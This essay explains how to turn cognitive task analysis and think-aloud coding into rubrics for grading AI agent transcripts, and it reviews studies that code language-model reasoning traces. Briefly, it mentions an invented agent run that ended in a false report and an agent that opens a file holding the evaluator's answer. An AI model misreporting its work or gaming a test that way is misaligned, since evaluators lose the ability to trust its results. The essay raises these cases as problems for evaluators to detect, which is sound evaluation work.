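The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. According to Simon and Newell, the players picked a move, followed its consequences along a narrow line until they could judge the resulting position, and then went back to the position they started from to try another. De Groot called this "progressive deepening" and found it in every player he studied. A computer program that instead kept a list of promising positions and switched between them appeared to search more efficiently, so Simon and Newell attribute progressive deepening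 to the limits of human short-term memory.

De Groot's strongest players chose better moves than good amateurs, but they did not search clearly deeper or consider many more moves, so those two measures do little to distinguish the groups. The strongest players differed more in what they saw. After looking for a few seconds at a position from a real game, masters could put almost every piece back, and weaker players could not. In *Perception in Chess*, William Chase and Simon (1973) found that this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Much of the masters' skill therefore seems to have been recognition, which Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts people cannot report in detail. A coder who counted only the moves that players mentioned would have missed most of it.

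In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups and explain why. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students tended to group them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. The samples were small and the "experts" were still students, but the difference is a useful warning about coding schemes, because an agent that often writes "test accuracy" may still treat the problem as one about software versions.

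Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, wanted to know how people spend their time on a problem. He divided recordings into *episodes*, periods in which the solver works towards one goal, instead of coding single remarks. He labelled each episode as reading, analysis, exploration, planning, implementation or verification, and marked the transitions between episodes. Analysis means working closely from the problem's conditions and goals, while exploration is a looser search for something that might help. He then drew each attempt as a timeline with a row for each category.

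*Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) describes an archive of more than a hundred recordings of school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it whatever happened. Their timelines show a short stretch of reading and then one long exploration. The paper contrasts these with the timeline of a mathematician who spent more than half of the time making sense of a difficult geometry problem and often commented on how the work was going. The mathematician solved it, although many students who knew more geometry had failed.

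The expert's timeline shows that the students lost their time because they never reconsidered their approach, which neither a pass mark nor a list of correct steps would show. But it comes from only one expert, and it does not prove that more analysis would have helped the students succeed.

In *Using think-aloud interviews to characterize model-based reasoning in electronics*, Ríos, Pollard and colleagues (2019) studied a task closer to debugging. Ten physics students thought aloud while trying to correct the output of an amplifier circuit running far outside its recommended range. The researchers coded the recordings into five activities from an existing framework: making measurements, constructing models, comparing data with predictions, proposing causes and making revisions. The students spent most of their time on measurements, comparisons and revisions. Each activity occurred close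 in time to all the others, so the students did not work through them in order.

Some students proposed causes that did not follow from the discrepancy they had observed, and students often made revisions that did not follow from their proposed causes. A coder who only checked whether each activity occurred would still have given full marks for "proposes a cause" and "makes a revision". The same could happen with M3 and M4 in the invented task, so the coding scheme needs a rule for judging whether the repair addresses the cause the agent found.

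### What an evaluator of agents can borrow

Task analysis transfers directly to agent transcripts. Before opening a transcript of the invented task, the evaluator can list the routes to M3. An agent might compare the image files, read the code that divides the data, or retrain on a small clean sample and watch the accuracy drop. If the evaluator listed only the image comparison, coders would probably mark down a sound diagnosis reached by an unfamiliar route. Simon and Newell's warning applies here too. An agent that reproduces the discrepancy before it repairs the code has done what the task more or less requires. The evaluator learns more about this particular agent from which cause it chooses to test and how it responds to a failed test.

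Agent transcripts are in some ways easier to segment than recordings of speech, because tool calls and their results have exact boundaries and coders don't have to listen for pauses. But an agent can propose a cause, reject it and start on another in a single turn. Coders who give each turn one code will miss some of these steps, so they need either a rule like Waterman and Newell's, which limits each segment to one topic, or the option to give a turn several codes.

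The graph's treatment of returns is also worth keeping. Suppose the agent in the invented example first suspects that the fresh images are harder, tests this and finds no difference. It then goes back to the original discrepancy and compares the folders. The evaluator can code this as a return after a rejected hypothesis and distinguish it from a repeated command that yields nothing new. Run A has many of these repeated commands.

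Coders should also work blind where they can. The evaluator can remove the model's name and the pass mark, and show the transcript only up to the segment in question. A coder who knew that Run B ended in a false report might dismiss its comparison of the folders as luck. Some codes, such as whether a repair worked, need later evidence, and the evaluator can leave those for a second pass.

Ericsson and Simon's model of memory does not apply to a reasoning trace, because the trace does not come from a human short-term memory. When a person speaks at Level 1 or 2, the speech is supposed to be a by-product that does not change the thinking. But a language model produces each new word from the text before it, so its trace becomes part of the input to whatever comes next, unless the scaffold removes it. Simon and Newell noted that a system that worked in parallel, or stored information much faster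 than people do, might solve problems quite differently.

An evaluator can borrow the coding rules but has to be careful when describing why an agent did something. In the invented run that passed, the agent wrote down two possible causes and then compared the files, and a coder can record both steps. To claim that the agent compared the files *because* it suspected an overlap, the evaluator needs more evidence than the order of the two segments.

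## Asking experts which decisions matter

Before applying rules for coding a transcript, an evaluator has to decide what to code. For a puzzle like DONALD + GERALD, a researcher can work this out from the puzzle alone. But debugging a paper's code has no fixed set of moves, so the evaluator has to ask people who do it well. Cognitive task analysis offers several ways to ask them. The evaluator uses their answers to write a *rubric*, the list of things a coder looks for and credits.

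### Splitting the task into goals

*Hierarchical task analysis* starts from goals instead of actions. John Annett and others developed it in the 1960s, at first to train people who controlled steel and petrochemical plants. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) describes how the analyst states the overall goal as a state of affairs, splits it into subgoals, and writes a *plan*, which is the rule for the order in which to pursue them. At a supermarket checkout, for example, "obtain payment" splits into finding out how the customer wants to pay and then handling cash, a card or a cheque. If there is a problem with authorization, the cashier starts again.

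For every goal, the analyst asks what objective evidence would show that someone had reached it. Goals can be split into subgoals indefinitely, so Annett's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its severity is acceptably low.

Here is a rough analysis of the invented task:

```
0. Gap explained, corrected accuracy reported
   Plan: 1, then 2. Repeat 3 until a cause accounts for the gap.
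         Then 4 and 5. If 5 fails, return to 3. Otherwise 6.
   1. Working code
   2. Both accuracies reproduced
   3. Known cause
   4. Repaired code or data
   5. Confirmed repair
   6. Accurate report
```

The claim is about data leaks, so the evaluator doesn't need to split "working code" into steps for installing each library. "Known cause" needs more work, because the outline contains nothing about how a skilled person finds a cause.

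Annett prefers to describe a task as "achieve state x" rather than "do x". In complex tasks, people reach the same goal in different ways, so a list of actions can mislead. He also thinks the basic unit of analysis applies equally to human and machine operators, which makes the method a natural starting point for analyzing agents.

### Going back over one difficult case

An interviewer can fill in the missing part with the *critical decision method*, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe. It grew out of interviews with fire commanders. Researchers have also used it with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems, as *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* reports. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, give the procedure in detail:

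1. Choose a real incident, preferably a recent one, in which someone with less experience might have failed. Incidents with mistakes in them are useful.
2. Let the expert tell the whole story with few interruptions.
3. Build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment.
4. Mark the decision points, where the expert could have done something else or a less experienced person might have.
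5. Probe each decision point. What did the expert notice? What were they trying to achieve? What other information would have helped?
6. Ask what-if questions, such as what would have happened if the expert had not taken a certain action.

In one incident, a commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander thought of the usual harness, saw that it would not work, rejected another standard piece of equipment and then chose a ladder belt after thinking the rescue through. The commander never compared the three side by side. In Klein and MacGregor's model, experienced people recognize a situation as typical, consider the most typical response and look for another only if that one won't work. A rubric that requires listing several causes before testing one could therefore mark down real experts, even though the requirement sounds like good practice.

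The incidents may be months old, so Ericsson and Simon's doubts about retrospective reports apply. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites research in which people described incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview, though people can also repeat a wrong account consistently. Misremembering seems less of a problem for a rubric than for a theory of the expert's mind, because an expert who misremembers what revealed a leak may still name a check that finds leaks, and the evaluator can test that check.

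### A shorter set of interviews

The critical decision method takes up to two hours per incident and requires considerable practice. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, developed a less demanding alternative for people who design US Navy courses, who can use its three interviews separately or together.

For the *task diagram*, the expert divides the task into three to six steps and picks out those that need the most skill. This usually takes 20 minutes or less.

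In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer goes through a list of skills that experts tend to have, such as noticing what others miss, improvising and knowing when equipment is misleading. The expert gives a real example of each and explains which cues they used and why beginners find it hard. In one example, experienced firefighters searching a burning building stop, hold their breath and listen, whereas beginners sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

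In a *simulation interview*, the expert works through a prepared case, which can be as simple as a written scenario. The interviewer then asks what the expert would do at each main event, how they read the situation, which cues mattered and where a beginner might go wrong. If several experts get the same case, their answers show where more than one action is acceptable. This is perhaps the most useful interview for evaluating agents, because the evaluator already has a task to give the experts.

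Militello tested the interviews with 23 graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Experts and cognitive psychologists rated the results, and their ratings suggested that the students had obtained accurate and relevant information about how the interviewees think. This is encouraging for an evaluation team without a psychologist. But the students were writing training materials, and a rubric also has to work for grading performances.

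### How much experts leave out

Experts leave out much of what they do when they explain a task, so a rubric written directly by an expert would be quicker to produce but incomplete. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts who taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers filmed the lessons, interviewed the experts and compared both with a list of 46 steps they had drawn up with three other surgeons.

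| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

In the interviews, the experts described 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

The experts left out nearly three quarters of the decisions, which are what a rubric depends on most. But this result comes from three people and five decisions. The list also came from cognitive task analysis, so it may lack steps that no interview brings out, or include one surgeon's habits that the others had no reason to mention. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) found that surgeons who described a procedure from memory left out almost 70% of what a beginner needs. The review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal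 Resuscitation* gives about 70% as the typical share of critical decisions that medical experts leave out. The share may be lower for people who debug code, since they do much of their work in writing.

Even with prompting, the experts in the 2014 study left out about a third of the steps, so researchers usually ask several people. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found seven studies that described how the experts' knowledge was obtained. In all seven, researchers interviewed more than one expert and then worked towards a consensus. Three used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

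The choice of experts also matters. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are not always good guides to skill. Profession can make a large difference too. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* reports 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists in an operation to inject cement into a damaged vertebra. Surgeons and nurses had 18 in common, but anaesthetists shared only 5 with either. For the invented task, a machine-learning researcher and a software engineer might well disagree about what skilled work looks like.

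Evaluators can discover some cues only by watching experts work. Annett describes skilled operators who were not clear about how they reached an important decision. By blocking certain sources of information, experimenters discovered that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who judged fog by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., planes would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain that rule, so reading manuals can't replace watching experts and asking them questions. For the invented task, the evaluator could record the screens of two or three researchers while they try it, then ask them about the points where they paused or changed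 direction.

### Rubrics that already use these methods

Surgery has the clearest precedent for turning such interviews into scores. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* uses cognitive task analysis to decide what assessors should look for in an operation. Interviewers typically speak to more than 15 experts. They ask about errors, about effective and ineffective performance at each step, and about which step matters most for the patient. This takes about three to six months, which is longer than many evaluators of AI agents could spend on one task.

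The published work with AI is further from scoring a transcript. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models how maths teachers respond to a pupil's mistake. The model was developed with two teachers and checked with two others. In it, a teacher infers what kind of error the pupil made, chooses a strategy, and then identifies the strategy's purpose. Raters judged single replies rather than an agent's whole run. GPT-4's replies had an average preference rating of 0.54 without any decisions supplied, 0.95 with decisions from teachers, and 0.32 with random decisions. Replies written by the teachers averaged 1.26. The decisions therefore mattered, but GPT-4 did about as well (1.02) when it went through the same three steps and made the decisions itself.

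Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, fed the results of cognitive task analysis from three scientific tasks into a scoring rubric. The rubric recommends whether AI should do a task alone, advise a person or work with them, but it does not grade the AI's performance. Transect comes closer to doing that, because it applies expert-defined categories to agents' transcripts, though experts can define categories without interviews like these. An evaluator who adopts the whole procedure is therefore relying mostly on evidence from its use with people.

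### From an interview to milestones

In an invented interview, a machine-learning researcher describes a model that labelled 97% of the test photographs correctly but only 85% of new ones. The researcher blamed the lighting in the new photographs and spent two days adjusting them. Then the researcher noticed that the model did as well on the test photographs as on its training photographs, which is unusual, compared the files, and found many photographs in both sets. After the researcher removed the copies and retrained the model, its accuracy fell. But the researcher had also updated a software library, and had to rerun everything with the old version to find out which change was responsible.

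The interviewer asks what a beginner would have done, and the researcher answers, "Gone on tuning the model." The interviewer then asks what the researcher would have done if the comparison had found nothing. The researcher would have looked for resized or cropped copies, which comparing files would miss.

The evaluator combines this interview with the outline of goals, and adapts it to the task that the agent will get:

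| Decision | Cue | Common novice error | Observable sign in the transcript | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I trust this installation? | The code finishes without errors | Repeating a failed command | The paper's code finishes and prints an accuracy | M1 |
| Is the gap real? | Both accuracies match the reported ones | Taking the reported figures on trust | Results of about 94% and 81% from the same model | M2 |
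| What should I check first? | The model does equally well on training and test images | Tuning the model straight away | An early check that could rule out a likely cause | Quality: early test |
| Is a leak the cause? | The same images are in both sets | Treating a plausible cause as proven | A result that shows the overlap, which the agent names or acts on as the cause | M3 |
| Does a negative result settle it? | Altered copies would not match | Ruling out a leak too soon | A second check for altered copies | Quality: follow-up |
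| What needs repair? | The list of shared images | Changing the reported figure and leaving the data alone | Training and test data with no images in common | M4 |
| Did the repair work? | Accuracy falls to about 81% | Changing something else at the same time | A rerun that differs only in the repair | M5 |
| What can I report? | Every figure comes from a recorded result | Reporting a guess | A report that names the leak and gives an accuracy within one point of 81% | M6 |

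The evaluator can separate milestones from quality codes by asking whether a correct, well-supported report could exist without a given state. A report that identifies the leak as the cause needs working code, both accuracies, evidence of the overlap, data without the overlap and a rerun in which nothing else changed. These are M1 to M5, and the report itself is M6. The report does not need the clue about equal accuracy on training and test images, even though the expert used that clue to solve the case. An agent that always compares the files would reach M3 without it.

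M2 is a borderline milestone because the instruction already gives both accuracies, so an agent could find the duplicated images without reproducing either. But its report would then rely on an unchecked claim that the gap exists in this copy of the code. That seems a good enough reason to keep M2, and coders should look for it separately instead of inferring it from M3.

The wording of a milestone can also turn one expert's preference into a requirement. The researcher in the interview removed the copies and retrained the model. If M4 required that, coders would have to reject an agent that kept the original model and tested it on only the 632 test images that were not in the training folder. This agent would get the same 81% sooner. Defining M4 as "no image is in both the training data and the test data" allows both repairs. But it also allows an agent to delete all the test images, so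 the definition should add that a usable test set remains.

### Valid routes that no human takes

Experts can only describe how people work, and agents have different limits. Suppose an agent writes a script that reruns the paper's code 40 times, changing one thing in the set-up each time, and never says which cause it suspects. In one rerun the script splits the images again without duplicates, and the accuracy falls to 81%. The agent then looks at the original folders and finds the overlap. No researcher would start like this, and a coder would not give it the "early test" code. Yet the agent has reached M3, and it has better evidence than the expert had because it has also tested 39 other explanations.

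Whether the agent should lose credit for the 40 reruns depends on the claim being tested. They are irrelevant to whether it can find a leak, but they matter if the claim is that it would save a research group time and money. In that case, the evaluator can measure computing time directly. Resemblance to an expert is a poor substitute for checking whether the agent found the leak or measuring how much computing time it used.

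Asking more experts does not necessarily help. A group that has to reach a consensus may drop a method that only one member uses, so the evaluator should record such methods as alternatives.

Defining milestones by state removes most of the problem for M1 to M6, but quality codes describe how the agent works, so they need an "other" category. Wang, Zhang and colleagues offered "other" or "none of the above" as an option for each of the teachers' decisions. In an agent rubric, a coder who picks "other" should describe what the agent did, and an expert should decide whether it was sound. Some unfamiliar routes don't deserve credit, such as opening a file in which the evaluator had left the answer. The expert should judge the plan without seeing how it turned out.

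The evaluator should then read some trial runs and revise the rubric, much as Annett has analysts return to the people involved until any omissions are corrected. If 20 trial runs reveal two new ways to reach M3, the evaluator adds them to the coding examples and scores all 20 again. These runs should come from several agents, or the revised rubric may favour one model's habits. The evaluator should stop revising before scoring the runs used for the published claim, because it is easy to keep adding exceptions until a favoured agent does well.

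## Coding the reasoning a model writes out

An evaluator can confirm most milestones from tool calls and their results. Quality codes such as "early test" also depend on the reasoning trace, where the agent names possible causes, rejects some of them and says what it will check. Since 2025, researchers have coded large numbers of these traces with schemes from research on human thinking. Applying the schemes is fairly easy, but a code that indicates skill in a person may not indicate it in a model.

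### Choosing segments and codes

A program can easily find sentences, but the function of a sentence can depend on the passage around it. If an agent spends ten sentences checking its repair, one of them may be a plan for how to do the check, and a coder could call it either planning or verification. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels each paragraph as well as each sentence. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labels only sentences, which made it simpler to compare many models.

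If each segment gets one code, the percentages of segments with each code add up to 100, and the codes form a clear sequence. Allowing several codes per segment keeps more information, but the same words can then count more than once. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to check every trace for 28 codes, and the marked passages could overlap.

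Most schemes record whether a kind of thinking is present but not how good it is, so a pointless check and a decisive one both count as verification. Coders need to know the task well to judge quality, and they will probably disagree about it more often than about presence. The 28-code study scores each code as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2), but these scores can mix amount with quality. In an earlier version of the paper, the guidelines for "abstraction" give a 1 for occasional or shallow generalizing and a 2 for consistent and sophisticated generalizing, so a 2 could mean more abstraction, better abstraction or both.

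Evaluators also have to decide where the categories come from. Categories from an existing theory let them compare their results with decades of research on people, but some text won't fit any of them. Categories drawn from the traces fit better, though perhaps only for the agents that produced those traces. A sensible compromise is to start from a theory and add a category when the same kind of sentence repeatedly doesn't fit.

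Here are five invented sentences of reasoning from an agent looking for the data leak, coded with the sentence categories of Li, Zhang and colleagues.

| Invented sentence | Code | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|
| The task says the model gets 94% on the paper's images but 81% on the fresh ones. | Read | Repeats the question |
| Maybe the fresh images are just harder. | Explore | Makes a guess |
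| If some test images were also in the training folder, the 94% would be too high. | Analyze | Works out a relationship |
| Next I'll compare the files in the two folders. | Plan | Announces the next step |
| 1,368 of the 2,000 test images are in the training folder, so the 94% is wrong. | Verify | Judges whether a figure is correct |

The last sentence could also be coded "Analyze", because it draws a conclusion from a result. If the five sentences were one paragraph, the paragraph's code would be "General", which is for the main attempt at a solution, even though one sentence is a guess.

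None of these codes depends on whether a sentence is true or useful. "If the fresh images were harder, the training folder would be too large" makes no sense, but it would also be coded "Analyze". The sentence about comparing the files would be coded "Plan" even if the agent never compared them. For M3, a coder would need the last sentence and the tool result that supports it.

### Schoenfeld's episodes in DeepSeek-R1

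Li, Zhang and colleagues applied Schoenfeld's episode categories to DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its reasoning. They added a category, "Monitor", for hesitation and self-monitoring, such as "But wait, hold on." The model answered 1,385 questions from the maths part of the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers coded 38 responses by hand, two for each of the 19 skills in the test, with a total of 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

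Two researchers first coded five responses each with a draft guidebook and revised the unclear definitions. Three coders then trained until their inter-rater reliability reached "a certain level", for which the paper gives no figure, and coded the remaining responses.

Apart from staying in the same category, the most likely moves were from reading to analysis, from planning to implementation and from exploration to analysis. The researchers consider this strongly aligned with human behaviour, but they coded no human recordings for comparison. Almost any readable solution would also contain a plan followed by its execution.

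They also tested whether a judge model could replace the human coders. Across all the sentences, GPT-4.1 matched the human label 60% of the time without the guidebook and 68% of the time with the guidebook and some examples. With the guidebook and examples, it matched 81% of the labels on a test set made up of 30% of the data. The human coders labelled about 20% of the sentences in that set as verification, but GPT-4.1 labelled 28% that way, mostly because it mislabelled analysis and implementation. If an evaluator had rewarded verification, the judge model's errors would have inflated the total reward by about two fifths.

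### Fifteen models on olympiad problems

The December study by Li, Fan and colleagues is much larger. Fifteen models each answered 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems, and produced 410,991 sentences. The researchers added an eighth category, "Answer", because models usually end by stating a result in a prescribed format. They labelled all the responses to nine of the problems by hand and tested four judge models against those labels. GPT-5 agreed most often, matching 86% of the labels, so they used it to code the remaining responses. It received the guidebook and the earlier sentences with their labels, and it had to justify every label it assigned.

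GPT-4.1 also matched 86%, but it labelled only 855 sentences as verification, while people labelled 1,148 and GPT-5 labelled 1,249. (The paper reports 7,067 hand-coded sentences, but its error tables add up to 7,799.) In the SAT study, which used a different guidebook and different texts, GPT-4.1 had labelled too many sentences as verification, so an evaluator cannot measure a judge model's bias once and subtract it everywhere.

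The table shows how some of the models divided their text between four of the eight categories, as percentages of tokens.

| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% | 9,897 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning mode | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% | 12,931 |
| Qwen-3-32B, ordinary mode | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% | 2,649 |
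| o3-mini, final answer only | 32% | 35% | 1% | 5% | 1,027 |

With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3-32B spends much more of its text on exploring and checking. In the reasoning models, analysis and exploration tend to come early, implementation peaks in the middle and verification increases towards the end. OpenAI lets users see only o3-mini's final answer, so the 1% in that row does not mean the model hardly explores. Comparing it with DeepSeek-R1 on this measure would mean comparing o3-mini's final answer with the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes out.

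R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its episode percentages are close to DeepSeek-R1's, and Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that such training can pass on the structure of the reasoning as well as the answers. It passes on less of the ability to solve problems. In the corpus of Li, Kargupta and colleagues, which contains different and mostly easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 gets 84% of the text problems right and the small model gets 36%. The episode percentages alone give little reason to expect such a gap.

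### Episodes in right and wrong answers

Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five open reasoning models. The regression estimates the probability of a correct answer from features of the trace, including its length, the share of each episode and how often one episode followed another. A positive coefficient means that a feature goes with correct answers.

Exploration followed by monitoring had the largest positive coefficient (+0.41), followed by exploration then analysis (+0.31). The share of exploration had the most negative coefficient (−0.54), and total length was also negative (−0.36). A larger share of verification was associated with correct answers (+0.21), but verification immediately after exploration was associated with wrong ones (−0.45). The researchers suggest that in such cases the model checks an idea before working it out.

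These are correlations, and a hard problem can cause both a lot of exploration and a wrong answer. But they do show that a coding scheme can't measure skill by giving one point for every act of verification.

The amount of verification also depends on the task. On 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the reasoning mode of Qwen-3-32B spent 56% of its text on verification, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 spent 8%. Checking easy sums at that length does not suggest greater skill.

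### Twenty-eight elements in people and models

The episode studies had no human recordings to compare with. Li, Kargupta and colleagues collected some, and used a much finer scheme of 28 "cognitive elements" drawn from research in cognitive science:

| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence, building complex ideas from simpler ones |
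| Control of one's own thinking | 5 | Self-awareness, goal management, evaluation of progress |
| Ways of organizing knowledge | 7 | In sequence, by cause and effect, as a hierarchy |
| Operations on that knowledge | 12 | Selective attention, verification, forward chaining, backtracking |

Selective attention means focusing on the relevant details and ignoring the rest. Forward chaining means reasoning step by step from known facts towards the goal. The invented sentence "If some test images were also in the training folder, the 94% would be too high" could count as forward chaining, organization by cause and effect, and logical coherence at the same time.

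In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, the corpus has 192,212 traces. 16 text models, which each answered 10,597 problems, produced 169,552 of them, and a model that answered questions about audio recordings produced 4,660. The other 18,000 are about images. The paper counts them as an eighteenth model, but they are a curated dataset of existing solutions and of templates that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refined.

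To compare models with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that need no expert knowledge. Ten are story problems that involve a calculation, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases with several interests to weigh. One of the diagnosis problems is about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. The researchers recruited 240 people online to think aloud while solving some of the problems, and kept 1,346 transcripts with a median length of 326 words. They compared these with 450 model traces, one per problem from each of 15 text models.

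GPT-4.1 scored every trace for every element. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' traces, even after correcting for length. Self-awareness and awareness of the situation were among the exceptions. Part of the difference may arise because people leave practised steps unsaid when they speak.

### How reliable are the 28 codes?

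The appendix describes how the researchers developed the instructions for GPT-4.1. They recorded 18 people in a pilot study, and two annotators scored each transcript for all 28 elements. The lower of the two scores was kept, so an element counted as present only if both annotators found it. The researchers then revised the instructions over several rounds, while the same annotators reviewed GPT-4.1's labels and reasons.

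This is a careful way to write instructions, but it does not measure reliability, and the appendix gives no agreement figure for the traces. The paper's only agreement coefficient, a moderate 0.593, comes from coding research papers about AI reasoning. Reviewers who read the reason for a label before judging it may also accept labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The pilot transcripts all came from people, so GPT-4.1 may be more or less accurate at coding model text, and that difference in accuracy could be mistaken for a difference between people and models.

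### Wrong answers that remain coherent

The most important result for scoring is that logical coherence differs much less between right and wrong answers in models than in people. People's average coherence score, adjusted for length, was 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the averages were 1.94 and about 1.77. People's failed reasoning usually sounds confused, but a model's can still read like a good argument. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, whether or not the reasoning works.

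The size of the difference is less certain. The averages imply that only about 90 of the 450 model traces were wrong. GPT-4.1 judged both the coherence of each trace and the correctness of its answer. For open-ended problems it compared the answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a speaker who rambled but had a reasonable view may have lost points for both coherence and correctness. A scale that stops at 2 also cannot show much variation among traces that nearly all score 2. The general pattern still seems plausible to me, because these models learn to produce fluent text first.

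Other elements did differ between models' correct and wrong traces. Verification averaged 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in wrong ones, and evaluation of progress averaged 1.06 and 0.46. The gaps were smaller in people (0.55 and 0.32 for verification). Models showed more self-awareness when they were right, but in people it took up a larger share of wrong attempts, in which some remarked that they were bad at this type of problem. A coder who deducted credit for expressions of doubt because doubt accompanies failure in people would penalize the better model traces.

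### Longer traces collect more codes

A longer trace has more room for every kind of thinking. In the matched set of human and model traces, the rank correlation between length and total score was 0.64 for people and 0.76 for models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues therefore adjust each score with the logarithm of the trace's length in words:

```
adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words)
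```

Scores are adjusted for length using the logarithm of the trace's word count, and a trace of the median length, 368 words, keeps its score. A score of 2 becomes about 1.7 in a trace of 1,000 words and about 2.6 in a trace of 100 words. The logarithm was chosen because each doubling of length added a similar amount to people's total scores. It also explained 58% of the variation in the models' totals, compared with 6% for length itself.

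At the median lengths of 475 words for models and 326 for people, the adjustment lowers the models' scores by only about 4% and raises people's by about 2%. It removes the effect of length completely only if total scores are proportional to the logarithm of length, which they may not be even if they rise by a steady amount with each doubling of length. The researchers' other measure, an element's share of the trace's total score, depends less on length, but a share can rise just because other elements become rarer.

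The same change can look very different as a token count and as a share of the text. Li, Fan and colleagues examined L1, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that its developers trained to reason more briefly. L1 wrote 85% fewer tokens of verification than the original model, but verification's share of the text fell only from 11% to 7%.

### Guiding models with successful patterns

The order of the elements may matter as well as their number. Li, Kargupta and colleagues turn each trace into a graph whose nodes are elements. Two elements are linked when one's text follows the other's, lies inside it or covers nearly the same words. They summarize many such graphs in two patterns of up to seven elements each. The typical pattern starts with the element that most often comes first and then follows the most frequent links. The successful pattern follows the elements and links most strongly associated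 with correct answers.

They measure that association with normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

```
NPMI = log( p(element and correct) / (p(element) × p(correct)) )
       / −log( p(element and correct) )
```

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 50 of 100 traces are correct, 40 contain selective attention, and 30 are in both groups. If selective attention and correctness were unrelated, we would expect 20 traces in both groups. The NPMI is then about 0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. An element that appears in almost every trace will score close to 0. On the open-ended cases, logical coherence was clearly present in 99% of model traces and had an NPMI of 0.04. In people, the figures were 54% and 0.48.

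On diagnosis problems, models most often began with forward chaining, while the successful pattern began with selective attention, so the models tended to start solving before they had worked out what mattered. To test whether the successful patterns help, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn them into written instructions for each type of problem. They then gave 15 models 50 problems of each of 11 types, with the instructions placed before each problem. Each model had originally solved half of its problems, so the test could show harm as well as improvement.

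The five most accurate models improved from 59.0% to 64.3%, with an average gain of 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems. The middle five gained 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points. DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 13.1 points. The researchers think that following a plan with several phases is itself demanding, so weak models lose more from the disruption than they gain.

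This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers added instructions and measured the result. But they compared the instructions with no instructions, so the gain may come from detailed advice in general and not from this order of elements. The largest gain for the strong models, 18.8 points, was on dilemmas. Those answers were mostly compared with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote the instructions, so some of the gain could come from imitating its style.

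### Which codes deserve credit

An evaluator should test whether a code is associated with success in agents, whatever it indicates in people. For the invented task, the evaluator can compare passing and failing runs by the same agent to see whether "early test" is more common in the passing ones. Comparing runs on the same task prevents differences in task difficulty from affecting the result. A code that nearly every run receives can't help distinguish passing runs from failing ones, even if it marks good behaviour.

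Suppose the agent's passing runs average 60 turns and 4 checks, and its failing runs average 300 turns and 12 checks. A count makes the failing runs look three times as careful. Dividing checks by turns reverses the order, with about 7% for the passing runs and 4% for the failing ones. But a rate also gives an agent a lower score for the same checks if it spends 50 more turns usefully reading the code.

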